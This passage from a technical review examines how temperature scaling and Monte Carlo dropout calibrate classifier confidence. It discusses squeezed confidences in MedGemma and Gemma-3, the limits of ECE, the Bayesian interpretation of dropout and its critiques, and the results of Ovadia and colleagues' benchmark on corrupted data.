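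Temperature scaling normally needs a probability for every class, but here each answer had only one confidence score. Sinhal and colleagues therefore treated "right" and "wrong" as the two classes. They converted each confidence c to its log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), divided by T and converted the result back. The log-odds serve as the margin, so a confidence that starts above 0.5 stays above 0.5 however large T is, even though the task has nine classes.

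No finite temperature minimized the loss. The log-odds added up to 16,336 over the errors and 10,947 over the correct answers. When the first total is at least as large as the second and every confidence is above 0.5, raising T always lowers the loss. The search stopped at 200 because that was the highest value it allowed. By then the NLL had fallen from 2.091 to 0.695, almost the same as the 0.693 that comes from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5.

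All the scaled confidences were within 0.02 of 0.5. The ECE fell from 0.553 to 0.106, but the failure AUROC did not change. Some calibration error remained because temperature scaling could not lower the confidence below 0.5 to match the accuracy of 0.41. A correction with an added constant could have lowered it that far.

Sinhal and colleagues ran the same test on Gemma-3, the general-purpose model that MedGemma was built from. Its accuracy was lower, at 35.5%, and its fitted temperature also hit the limit of 200. But Gemma-3's confidences took nine different values, and its failure AUROC was 0.70. Sending the least confident answers to a specialist raised the accuracy of the rest by 0.114, averaged over nearly all possible referral rates. The two models therefore differed greatly in how well they ranked their errors, even though they had the same fitted temperature and equally squeezed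 confidences.

The tests also included images from other patients, collected and stained separately. MedGemma's accuracy on these images was about 35%, but its scaled confidences stayed near 0.50, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew to about 0.15.

Such fits are common enough that some researchers plan for them. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) estimates how likely AI agents are to have completed a task correctly. It uses the same two-outcome scaling and sets T to 15 when the loss has no finite minimum. At that temperature, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.58 and 0.90 becomes 0.54.

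### When a shift shrinks the margins

A temperature that suits clean data can also produce a narrow range if shifted inputs have smaller margins. Suppose T is 4 and clean margins run from 2 to 8, giving two-class confidences from 0.62 to 0.88. A shift then cuts every margin to a quarter, to between 0.5 and 2, and the scaled confidences run from 0.53 to 0.62. Without scaling, confidences on the shifted inputs would run from 0.62 to 0.88.

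Cutting the margins to a quarter of their size has the same effect as quadrupling the temperature. Whether the resulting confidences are too low depends on how far accuracy has fallen. If half the inputs are at each end of the range, the mean confidence is 0.58. That is about right if accuracy has dropped to 58%, but if the network still gets 80% of inputs right, it is underconfident by 0.22.

There is little direct evidence that this happens in practice. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) says that the overall scale of the logits often changes under shift, but not whether the logits usually shrink or grow. The closest example of overcorrection comes from *ufakzeka-karar* (2026), which introduces a Turkish-language model that chooses among listed answers. One version of the model had never trained on a set of customer-support questions, and temperature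 scaling raised its smoothed ECE on them from 0.027 to 0.045. The paper suggests that the temperature was fitted to validation data on which the model was mildly overconfident, and so lowered confidence too much on questions with a different confidence level. This result fits overcorrection, but the increase is small, and the paper gives no interval for it.

Other shifts leave the margins almost unchanged. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B on food photographs with four possible answers. In severe low light, its accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, but the average probability it assigned to the words of its answers fell by only 0.057. Shifts can even enlarge the logits, as in Bahi's example of noisy graphs. The second route to a narrow range is therefore possible, but these results give no reason to expect it in general.

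### Ranking, thresholds and rounding

With two classes, narrowing the range of confidences doesn't change their order, because a larger margin gives a higher confidence at every temperature. The failure AUROC and the risk-coverage curve therefore stay the same. A hospital that refers the least confident 15% of its images to a specialist will refer the same images before and after scaling. With three or more classes, scaling can reorder some inputs, but Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that it hardly helped to separate right from wrong predictions.

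A fixed threshold is different. If a system answers only when its confidence is at least 0.8, the margin has to be at least

$$T \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.39\,T$$

When margins range from 2 to 8, the system answers every input at T = 1. At T = 4 it answers only inputs with margins above 5.5. At T = 20 it answers none, because an input would need a margin of 27.7.

Declining every prediction is sometimes correct. In the example with 60% accuracy at both margins, the unscaled model would pass every prediction at a threshold of 0.8 and be wrong on 40% of them. For a model like Gemma-3, however, keeping the threshold unchanged would discard a ranking that still has some value. The engineers can keep the old decisions by applying the same scaling to the threshold, which changes 0.8 to 0.517 at T = 20.

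A threshold inside a narrow range must be set precisely. At T = 20, moving the threshold by 0.01 changes the required margin by about 0.8, more than an eighth of the distance from 2 to 8. At T = 4, the same adjustment near a confidence of 0.75 changes the required margin by only about 0.2.

Rounding can then destroy the ranking that scaling preserved. At a temperature of 200, every original confidence from 0.02 to 0.98 becomes 0.50 when rounded to two decimals. Predictions that round to the same value are tied, and the system has to choose between them arbitrarily. Even before any scaling, 92% of image pairs were tied on MedGemma's stated confidence. On a sample of 1,800 images, Sinhal and colleagues put the tied images in 200 random orders. The average accuracy of the answers the system kept ranged from 0.328 to 0.386, depending only on the order.

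Rounding can also erase the differences between saturated confidences. At T = 1, all two-class margins above 5.3 round to 1.00. A temperature of 4 separates them, but only if it is applied before rounding. This matters when only the published probabilities are available. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fits its temperatures to such probabilities. If they have been rounded, the fitted temperature can only approximate the one that the logits would have given.

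### Why a low ECE can be misleading here

A narrow range of confidences makes the binned ECE harder to interpret. Suppose half of a network's predictions have a confidence of 0.525 and an accuracy of 0.42, and the other half have a confidence of 0.599 and an accuracy of 0.70. With ten equal bins, both groups fall between 0.5 and 0.6. The mean confidence in that bin is 0.562 and the accuracy is 0.56, so the ECE is 0.002. With twenty bins, the same predictions fall into two separate bins, and the ECE is 0.103.

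When nearly all confidences fall into one bin, the ECE only compares mean confidence with overall accuracy. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, warn that if a collapsed range matches the model's average accuracy, the ECE can be low even though the confidences are no longer useful for setting thresholds or for selective prediction. They were writing about language models that put almost all their probability on one answer, but temperature scaling makes this match more likely because fitting the temperature moves confidences towards the accuracy on the calibration set.

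Ferdous shows that temperature scaling can make calibration worse when the data change. Qwen2-VL's stated confidence was almost constant, averaging between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition. A temperature of 0.50, fitted on clean images, raised it to about 0.99 and cut the ECE on those images from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, the same temperature raised the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756. The ECE on clean images was low because the model was 99% accurate there, which matched its nearly constant scaled confidence. On the same images, the stated confidence was about as good as chance at separating wrong answers from right ones, with a failure AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.92 for the model's word probabilities. Plots of confidence against accuracy looked much the same for both.

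### How common the effect is

There is little evidence of this narrowing, because most studies report a fitted temperature and an ECE without showing how the confidences are distributed. None of the studies in this section plots a model's confidences before and after scaling on both clean and shifted data. Fitted temperatures are only indirect evidence, and many are too close to 1 to narrow the range noticeably.

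Some temperatures are below 1. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, the temperatures for the chest X-ray models were between 0.75 and 0.82. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an average of 0.62 for two networks that classify brain scans. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports temperatures of 1.19 and 1.35 for pixel-by-pixel image labeling. A temperature of 1.35 lowers a two-class confidence of 0.95 to 0.90.

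Scaling can also widen a narrow range of confidences. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a text classifier that was right more than 90% of the time but had confidences clustered between 0.15 and 0.65. After scaling, the confidences spread from 0 to 1, the ECE fell from 0.515 to 0.040, and more thresholds became useful. The reported temperature is 10. Dividing the logits by 10 would have lowered the confidences further, so the logits were presumably multiplied by 10 instead.

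*Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gardoș, 2026) reports a result that looks like squeezing but is hard to rely on. Temperature scaling worsened the ECE of a two-class image detector from 0.138 to 0.255. The detector was 93% accurate, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of the 0.255, and the rest has to be underconfidence. But the NLL also rose, from 0.18 to 0.32, on test images drawn from the same collection as the validation images. A temperature that minimises the NLL on the validation images should not nearly double it on the test images, so a mistake in fitting or applying the temperature is a more likely explanation.

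The histograms in Chidambaram and Ge don't show this narrowing. Their two-class network's probabilities still piled up near 0 and 1 after scaling. But their results on ordinary images also suggest that the search for T stopped too early. On CIFAR-100 with no added label noise, the NLL after scaling was 5.50, while giving all 100 classes equal probability would score 4.61. The histograms therefore can't show how the best temperature would have changed the probabilities.

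Temperature scaling probably rarely squeezes confidences severely in image classifiers with many classes and good accuracy. Severe squeezing is more likely when a model is correct about half the time or less and a single stated confidence is scaled as a two-outcome probability, as with MedGemma and Gemma-3.

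## How Monte Carlo dropout works and how it compares with exact Bayesian inference

Temperature scaling gives the same confidence to any two inputs with the same logits. Monte Carlo dropout can give them different confidence, because its confidence also depends on how much the prediction changes when random parts of the network are dropped.

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 as a training technique to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to learn its training examples too closely (Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee, *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). On each training pass, dropout sets each unit's output to zero with probability p, the dropout rate. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training and multiply the units' outputs by 1 − p, so that later layers receive about the same total input as during training.

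Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

1. Train the network with dropout, usually together with weight decay, a penalty on large weights.
2. Keep dropout on when classifying a new input.
3. Run the input through the network S times, with a new random dropout mask each time, and store the softmax probabilities.
4. Average the S probabilities for each class.

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_k^{(s)}$$

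The prediction is the class with the highest average probability across passes, and that average is the confidence. The method works on any network that already has dropout, and unlike temperature scaling it needs no calibration set. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

### The Bayesian reading

An ordinary network has one set of weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over all possible sets and averages its predictions over them. The distribution starts as a prior p(ω), which describes how plausible each set of weights ω is before training. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give the posterior p(ω | D), which favours weights that explain the labels. The prediction for an input x is then

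$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\omega)\,p(\omega\mid D)\,d\omega$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so Gal and Ghahramani replace the posterior with a simpler distribution q(ω). They draw from q by taking a fixed weight matrix M for each layer and setting random columns to zero. Each column holds the weights that lead out of one unit, so zeroing it has the same effect as switching the unit off. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) likewise states that drawing weights from q is identical to performing dropout in image networks.

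The matrices M should bring q as close as possible to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. Minimizing the divergence between q and the posterior amounts to minimizing

$$-\int q(\omega)\log p(D\mid\omega)\,d\omega+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\bigr)$$

The first term is the training loss averaged over all masks, and one random mask per training example gives an unbiased estimate of it. With a Gaussian prior, the second term is approximately a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Dividing by the number of training examples N gives, for a classifier,

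$$-\frac1N\sum_{n}\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\hat\omega_n)+\sum_i\frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N}\,\|M_i\|^2$$

where ω̂ₙ is the masked network for example n and l is a constant from the prior. (The full formula also penalizes the bias terms.) This is the loss of ordinary dropout training with weight decay, so anyone who has trained a network this way has already fitted q. Putting q in place of the posterior in the prediction formula and estimating the integral from S random draws gives Monte Carlo dropout.

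The derivation is weakest in its treatment of the second term. The distribution q puts all its probability on separate points while the prior is spread smoothly, so the KL divergence between them is infinite. The derivation avoids this by replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian. In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, Yarin Gal acknowledges that the bound diverges as the Gaussians shrink to points, and suggests a prior over a finite set of weights instead.

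### Predictive entropy and mutual information

The average doesn't show whether the masks agreed. Two further quantities, both measured in nats because they use natural logarithms, help with this. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities:

$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_k \bar p_k\ln\bar p_k$$

It is zero when the average is certain of one class and ln K when all K classes are equally likely, which is 0.69 for two classes. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes:

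$$I = H(\bar p)-\frac1S\sum_s H\bigl(p^{(s)}\bigr)$$

Suppose four dropout masks give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30 on one input, and all four give it 0.71 on another.

| | Masks disagree | Masks agree |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average entropy of one pass | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Mutual information | 0.22 | 0 |

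Both inputs have the same confidence, so an ECE or failure AUROC based on confidence does not distinguish them. Under the Bayesian reading, mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy of the passes measures aleatoric uncertainty. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg et al., 2018) uses a split of this kind to find the examples from which a model would learn most. With dropout, however, the split depends on how much the predictions vary between masks. If every mask gives the same prediction for an unfamiliar input, the mutual information is zero even when the true epistemic uncertainty is high.

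### Why averaging differs from a higher temperature

Switching dropout off also averages over masks, but Monte Carlo dropout averages the probabilities after the softmax, whereas switching dropout off can amount to averaging the logits before it. Labach and colleagues explain that, for a network with one hidden layer and a softmax, a single pass with dropout off gives the geometric mean of the outputs of all the masked networks, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the same as averaging the logits and then applying the softmax.

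In the example, the masks that disagree have logit differences of 4.60, 2.94, 0.41 and −0.85 in favour of the first class. Averaging these differences gives 1.77, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.86, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.71. For an input where all four masks give a difference of 1.77, both methods give a confidence of 0.86.

With dropout off, these two inputs have the same logits, so temperature scaling gives them the same confidence. A temperature of 2 would lower both confidences to 0.71. Monte Carlo dropout lowers confidence only for the input whose margin varies across masks. Because the softmax flattens out near 1, a mask with an unusually large margin raises the average confidence only a little, while one with an unusually small margin lowers it a lot.

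If the logit difference varies between masks roughly like a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, a standard approximation is

$$\bar p\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu/T_x}},\qquad T_x=\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi v}{8}}$$

Each input x then has its own temperature, which equals 1 where the masks agree and rises as they disagree more. For the four masks it is 1.67, which gives a confidence of 0.74, close to the true 0.71. The temperature can't fall below 1, so Monte Carlo dropout is poorly suited to correcting an underconfident network.

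Lopsided disagreement is an exception, because averaging the masks' probabilities can then raise confidence. If three masks give a logit difference of 2 and the fourth gives −5.9, the mean difference is almost zero and the confidence with dropout off is 0.51, but the average probability is 0.66.

### Why masks can agree on unfamiliar inputs

Nothing in this procedure makes the masks disagree when an input is unfamiliar. This is easiest to see when dropout acts only just before the last layer. Let c_k be the amount that unit k contributes to the margin with dropout off. The variance of the margin across masks is then

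$$v=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k c_k^2$$

Suppose the dropout rate is 0.5 and the margin is 4. If four units contribute 1 each, the variance is 4, and averaging across dropout masks lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.93. If 100 units contribute 0.04 each, the variance is 0.16, and the confidence stays at 0.98. Disagreement across masks is therefore larger when the prediction depends on fewer units. It may also be larger on unfamiliar inputs, but the variance formula doesn't include distance from the training data, and the training loss has no term that rewards disagreement away from that data.

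Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the variance from Monte Carlo dropout at any point on the straight line between two inputs cannot exceed the larger of its values at those inputs. The theorem covers networks with no dropout on the inputs and one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. As an input moves along a straight line, each hidden unit's output is either zero or changes linearly, so its square is convex. The variance is a weighted sum of these squares plus a constant, so it is also convex, which gives the bound.

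If such a network is certain about two separate clusters of training data, it must therefore also be certain about everything on the line between them. A better optimizer or a different prior can't change this. To check that exact inference behaves differently, Foong and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that draws weights from the posterior itself. On data in two clusters, its uncertainty was much larger in the gap than near the data, while Monte Carlo dropout was as confident in the gap as at the clusters.

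The theorem does not extend to deeper networks. With the right weights, a network with two hidden layers can match any continuous pattern of means and variances as closely as desired. But training may not find those weights, and Foong and colleagues report that similar failures can persist in deeper networks.

### Tests on small problems

On small problems, researchers can compare dropout with a model whose uncertainty they can compute exactly or almost exactly. They usually use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. With the settings used in these tests, its predictions become less certain as inputs move away from the training data.

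Gal and Ghahramani made this comparison on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa, Hawaii. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units and dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2, then extended the predictions well beyond the data. With dropout off, the network predicted an unreasonable value with high confidence. The Gaussian process and Monte Carlo dropout also predicted unreasonable values, but with much wider uncertainty bands.

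The bands kept widening only with ReLU units. With tanh units, whose outputs level off, the bands stayed bounded, and the plot shows eight standard deviations instead of two to make them visible. Gal and Ghahramani's explanation is that the two kinds of unit approximate different Gaussian processes. The variance formula suggests a simpler one, that ReLU outputs keep growing outside the range of the data and add more to the variance as they do. Either way, the widening depends on the choice of unit, so these plots don't show that dropout's uncertainty increases on unfamiliar inputs in general.

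Estimating uncertainty was harder in gaps inside the data. *Uncertainty Quality*, another chapter of Gal's thesis, removes several stretches from a record of solar irradiance and uses both models to fill them in. The dropout bands widened in the gaps but, according to the chapter, considerably underestimated the uncertainty.

In the original paper, Monte Carlo dropout gave the test data a higher average log-likelihood than two other approximate Bayesian methods on all ten regression datasets. But the test examples were random samples from the same data as the training examples, so these results don't measure performance under distribution shift.

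The paper's only classification test with shifted inputs used 12 images of a handwritten 1 at increasing rotations. The network classified the first five images as a 1, the next two as a 5 and the last five as a 7. For the images classified as a 5, the predicted probabilities varied widely over 100 passes, and Gal and Ghahramani suggest having a person label such images. The test illustrates how disagreement between passes can flag uncertain predictions, but with one digit and no error rates it can't show how often it does so.

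Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021) looked for failures in classification in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. They placed two compact clusters of 200 points each on a plane, one per class, and measured uncertainty by predictive entropy. The Gaussian process was uncertain everywhere far from the clusters. Monte Carlo dropout was uncertain only near the boundary between the classes, and very confident in large regions without data. Changing the dropout rate, the number of layers and the number of units made no real difference.

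This happens because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Far from the data, each masked network's margin grows in proportion to the distance, so its probabilities approach 0 or 1. The average probability for a class then approaches the share of masked networks that favour it. If 99 out of 100 masked networks assign a point to the same class, the confidence approaches 0.99 as the point moves farther from the data.

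In a second test, Liu and colleagues trained networks on handwritten 0s and 1s only and gave them blends of the two:

$$x_t = t\,x_1+(1-t)\,x_0,\qquad -1\le t\le 2$$

Values of t between 0 and 1 mix the two images, and values outside that range exaggerate the differences between them. Every method was uncertain near t = 0.5, but only the Gaussian process was uncertain outside the range from 0 to 1. Monte Carlo dropout missed those exaggerated images, but the same network did much better at detecting real digits it had never seen. Its average entropy was between 0.33 and 0.50 for the digits 2 to 9, compared with 0.04 for 0s and 0.02 for 1s, where the maximum possible is 0.69.

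Bayesian neural networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also failed on the exaggerated blends, so dropout's approximation can't be the only cause of the failure. This is consistent with the result of Foong and colleagues, who measured the spread of a numerical output. A classifier's logits can vary widely between sets of weights without changing the predicted class or making it much less probable.

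*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025), the most recent of these comparisons, tested a Gaussian process, a Bayesian network with weights sampled from its posterior, and Monte Carlo dropout. Each model was fitted to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve, with none from the middle of the range. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. The two Bayesian models became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout network's uncertainty band had nearly the same width everywhere, and was sometimes narrower away from the data than near it.

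A two-dimensional version gave the same result. The training points surrounded a circular hole containing ripples that were absent from the training data. The Gaussian process's uncertainty was higher inside the hole. The dropout network made large errors there, but its variance was the same as elsewhere.

Combining dropout networks trained from different random starting weights gave uncertainty bands much more like the Bayesian ones, because networks that agree on the training data often differ where there is no data. Dropout masks share one set of trained weights, so they can't show this kind of variation. However, the networks were small, and *Deep Insights* recommends large ones for better uncertainty estimates. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting Monte Carlo dropout completely would require further experiments.

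Some unfavourable comparisons are weak evidence about dropout as people normally use it. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods for predicting quantities in a model of turbulent flow, and Monte Carlo dropout was the least accurate. But the paper gives its dropout rate as 0.1%, and the hidden layers had only 20 units each. At that rate, most passes would drop no units and would therefore give the same prediction for a given input.

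### Whether the spread shrinks with more data

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows. Ian Osband objected at a workshop in 2016 that dropout's spread need not do so. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, correct and extend his analysis of the simplest possible case. The network's output is the sum of K equal weights, minus those that dropout removes, and its task is to predict the average ȳ of a set of numbers. Minimizing the squared error gives a variance across masks of

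$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\frac{K\,p(1-p)\,\bar y^{2}}{(K-Kp+p)^2}$$

This formula doesn't include the number of training examples or their noise. With exact inference, known noise and a flat prior, the variance would be the noise variance divided by the number of examples. The table compares the two variances for 500 weights and an average of 10.

| Examples | Noise, standard deviation | Dropout variance, p = 0.2 | Dropout variance, p = 0.5 | Exact posterior variance |
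|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| 3,200 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.199 | 0.0003 |
| 3,200 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.199 | 0.031 |

When Verdoja and Kyrki trained such networks on 3,200 examples, they measured variances of 0.058 to 0.076 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.214 to 0.249 at a rate of 0.5. Under the formula, the variance is also proportional to the square of the answer, and they saw the spread grow with output size in a small nonlinear network too. Not everything carries over to other networks. For example, Djupskås and colleagues found that noisier data did widen the dropout bands.

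*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives a more general argument that holds for any network. Copying every training example many times leaves the average loss unchanged, so with the same weight decay and dropout rate, the best weights and the spread of the dropout predictions are also unchanged. Under Bayes' rule, the copies would count as new observations and narrow the posterior. The argument leaves out that, in the Bayesian derivation, weight decay should shrink as the number of training examples, N, grows. However, weaker weight decay does not reduce the random removal of units.

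The main reply is to let the dropout rate depend on the data. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept that a fixed rate is a problem, because a network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which must also fit the data. They replace the on-or-off masks with a smooth approximation so that training can adjust the rate along with the weights. The KL term pushes the rate towards 0.5, more strongly in larger networks, but this effect weakens as the amount of data grows.

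*Deep Insights* works this out exactly for linear regression. With unlimited data, the best dropout rate is zero and q shrinks to a single point, as a Bayesian posterior should. The chapter also reports that the bound is not always a good guide for choosing the dropout rate. For one assumed noise level, the bound was best at a rate of 0.5, although the network predicted new data better without dropout.

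Gal and colleagues tested the method on noisy points from a straight line, using networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the number of points rose from 10 to 10,000, the learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. Epistemic uncertainty also fell, though apparently slowly. *Deep Insights* plots a similar experiment on an axis that runs only from 0.6 to 1.1, so the standard deviation probably dropped by about half. In an exact Bayesian fit of a straight line, a thousand times as much data would reduce it by a factor of about 30. This is consistent with Osband and colleagues' reservation that the method improves the approximation in the limit but guarantees neither how fast it converges nor how close it comes to exact inference.

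The objection therefore still applies to networks with a fixed dropout rate. Learning the rate partly addresses it, because the spread then shrinks when it should.

### Whether the method is Bayesian at all

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the shape of the approximate posterior q. Suppose a model has two weights, training sets them to 3 and 2, and dropout can remove either one. q allows only four possibilities: (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). The dropout rate fixes their probabilities. Training can move the first point, but that point determines the other three, whatever the true posterior looks like.

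They demonstrate this on a ten-weight regression model whose posterior they could compute exactly. Dropout allowed 1,024 functions, none of which was the true one, so it gave the true model zero probability. All the Gaussian approximations they tried gave the true model a positive density. They conclude that Monte Carlo dropout is essentially non-Bayesian, or at best approximates a different model whose prior makes many zero weights likely.

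Giving the exact truth zero probability is a minor defect, since any finite collection of networks shares it and can still make good predictions on average. The fixed positions matter more because they explain why the spread can stay the same when a Bayesian posterior would narrow, and why it need not grow where data are missing. Gal and Ghahramani show which objective dropout training approximately minimizes, but they don't show that the minimum is close to the posterior, and in these small examples it often isn't.

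### What the small tests imply for large classifiers

One clear counterexample in a small test is enough to show that Monte Carlo dropout doesn't always become less certain away from the training data, but small tests can't tell us how often it fails this way in a large image classifier.

In regression, the spread of predictions across dropout masks is the reported uncertainty. In a classifier, the effect of this spread on confidence depends on the average logit margin. If the margin has a standard deviation of 2 across masks, confidence falls noticeably when the average margin is 4 but stays above 0.999 when it is 12. A large network with very large margins could therefore remain overconfident on shifted inputs even if its outputs varied more across masks there.

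Dropout's performance also depends on the kind of shift. Liu and colleagues found high confidence on points far beyond the training data, on the same side of the decision boundary as one of the classes. Blur removes details that distinguish the classes, so it may instead move a photograph towards the boundary, where dropout gave high uncertainty. Dropout could therefore work better on corrupted photographs than the plots of regions without training data suggest.

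Gaussian processes are also a less obvious standard for images, because they depend on a measure of similarity between inputs, which is easy to choose for points on a plane but hard for photographs. Even for the handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues gave the Gaussian process 20 features from a trained neural network instead of the pixels, so its success depended partly on those features.

Their largest test did not include a Gaussian process. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a dropout rate of 0.2 after each convolutional layer. It reached 89% accuracy. They then gave it photographs from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Averaging over 20 dropout masks detected these images better than a single pass with dropout off, but the network still made confident predictions for many of them, some with confidence above 0.9.

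## Benchmarks with corruption added in steps

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared uncertainty methods, including temperature scaling and Monte Carlo dropout, on test data corrupted in graded steps. They believed this was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of such methods under distribution shift.

### The 2019 experiment

The main tests used a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. Each network classified its ordinary test set and then 80 damaged copies of it, made with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. The corruptions, which include noise and blur, came from a collection Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published the same year.

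Ovadia and colleagues fitted the temperature on undamaged validation images and used the same value for all 80 corrupted copies. For Monte Carlo dropout, they applied dropout before every convolutional and dense layer, but not to the input pixels, and averaged the predictions from 128 passes per image. They also tested deep ensembles of ten separately trained networks. The ensembles did best on most measures, so the other methods are compared with them here.

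On every dataset except ImageNet, an automatic search tuned the dropout rate and other training settings to minimize NLL on validation data, so the dropout rate was fitted to clean data, much as T was.

A third large test used the Criteo dataset, which contains 37 million online advertisements. The task has only two classes, because the model predicts whether or not someone clicked on each ad. About a quarter of the examples are clicks. To simulate shift, the experimenters gave each categorical feature (one with named values instead of a number) the same probability of being replaced with a random value, and raised that probability in steps.

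### Calibration error on the damaged data

Each corrupted copy of a test set gives one ECE per method. The table shows the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of those values. The last column is the ECE for temperature scaling minus the ECE for dropout.

| Dataset | Percentile | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble | Dropout's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25th | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.001 |
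| | 50th | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.015 |
| | 75th | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 | 0.006 |
| ImageNet | 25th | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| | 50th | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.029 |
| | 75th | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 | 0.020 |
| Criteo | 25th | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.012 |
| | 50th | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 | 0.028 |
| | 75th | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.033 |

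Both methods improved calibration on corrupted images, and dropout improved it more. At the median, temperature scaling reduced the plain network's expected calibration error (ECE) by 61% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on ImageNet, while dropout reduced it by 73% and 58%.

Ovadia and colleagues conclude that methods that account for epistemic uncertainty significantly outperform temperature scaling as the shift grows. The table clearly supports this for ensembles on images. Dropout's lead over temperature scaling on images is largest at the median and then shrinks. On CIFAR-10, dropout and temperature scaling both have an ECE of almost 0.18 at the 75th percentile, compared with 0.11 for the ensemble. Dropout's lead keeps growing only on Criteo.

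The percentiles were computed separately for each method, so a row may compare the methods on different corruptions. For example, dropout's worst quarter could consist mostly of noisy images and temperature scaling's mostly of blurred ones. Small differences such as 0.001 and 0.006 are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

### Whether dropout consistently beat temperature scaling

The paper also says that dropout "consistently performed better than temperature scaling". Its tables cover three measures (ECE, Brier score and NLL) at three percentiles on three datasets, and dropout does better in 21 of these 27 comparisons. The six where it does worse are Brier score and NLL at all three percentiles on ImageNet.

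| Median on corrupted ImageNet | Plain network | Temperature scaling | Last-layer dropout | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.043 |
| Brier score | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.723 | 0.754 |
| NLL | 2.912 | 2.837 | 2.858 | 3.046 |

Dropout's probabilities were the best calibrated of the four but the least accurate overall. Even the plain network had a better Brier score and NLL.

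In the paper's tables, the CIFAR-10 values for NLL fall from the "25th" percentile to the "75th", so the labels appear to be reversed. The medians are unaffected. The paper's formula for the Brier score divides by the number of classes, but the tabulated scores evidently aren't divided. With ten classes, the divided score could not exceed 0.2, but the CIFAR-10 table has values up to 0.747.

The Brier score shows where dropout lost on ImageNet. Ovadia and colleagues split it over all the classes, so the uncertainty term depends only on how common each class is. It is therefore the same for every method. ImageNet's test classes are equally common, which makes the term 0.999:

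$$\text{Brier} = 0.999 + \text{reliability} - \text{resolution}$$

Dropout's median score is 0.028 higher than temperature scaling's. If dropout's reliability term is smaller, as its lower ECE suggests, its resolution must be worse by more than 0.028, which means its averaged probabilities contained less information about which class was correct.

Lower accuracy is the likeliest reason. Take a network with many classes that gives every prediction the same confidence p, spreads the remaining probability thinly, and is right on a share a of the images. Its Brier score is approximately

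$$1 - a^2 + (p-a)^2$$

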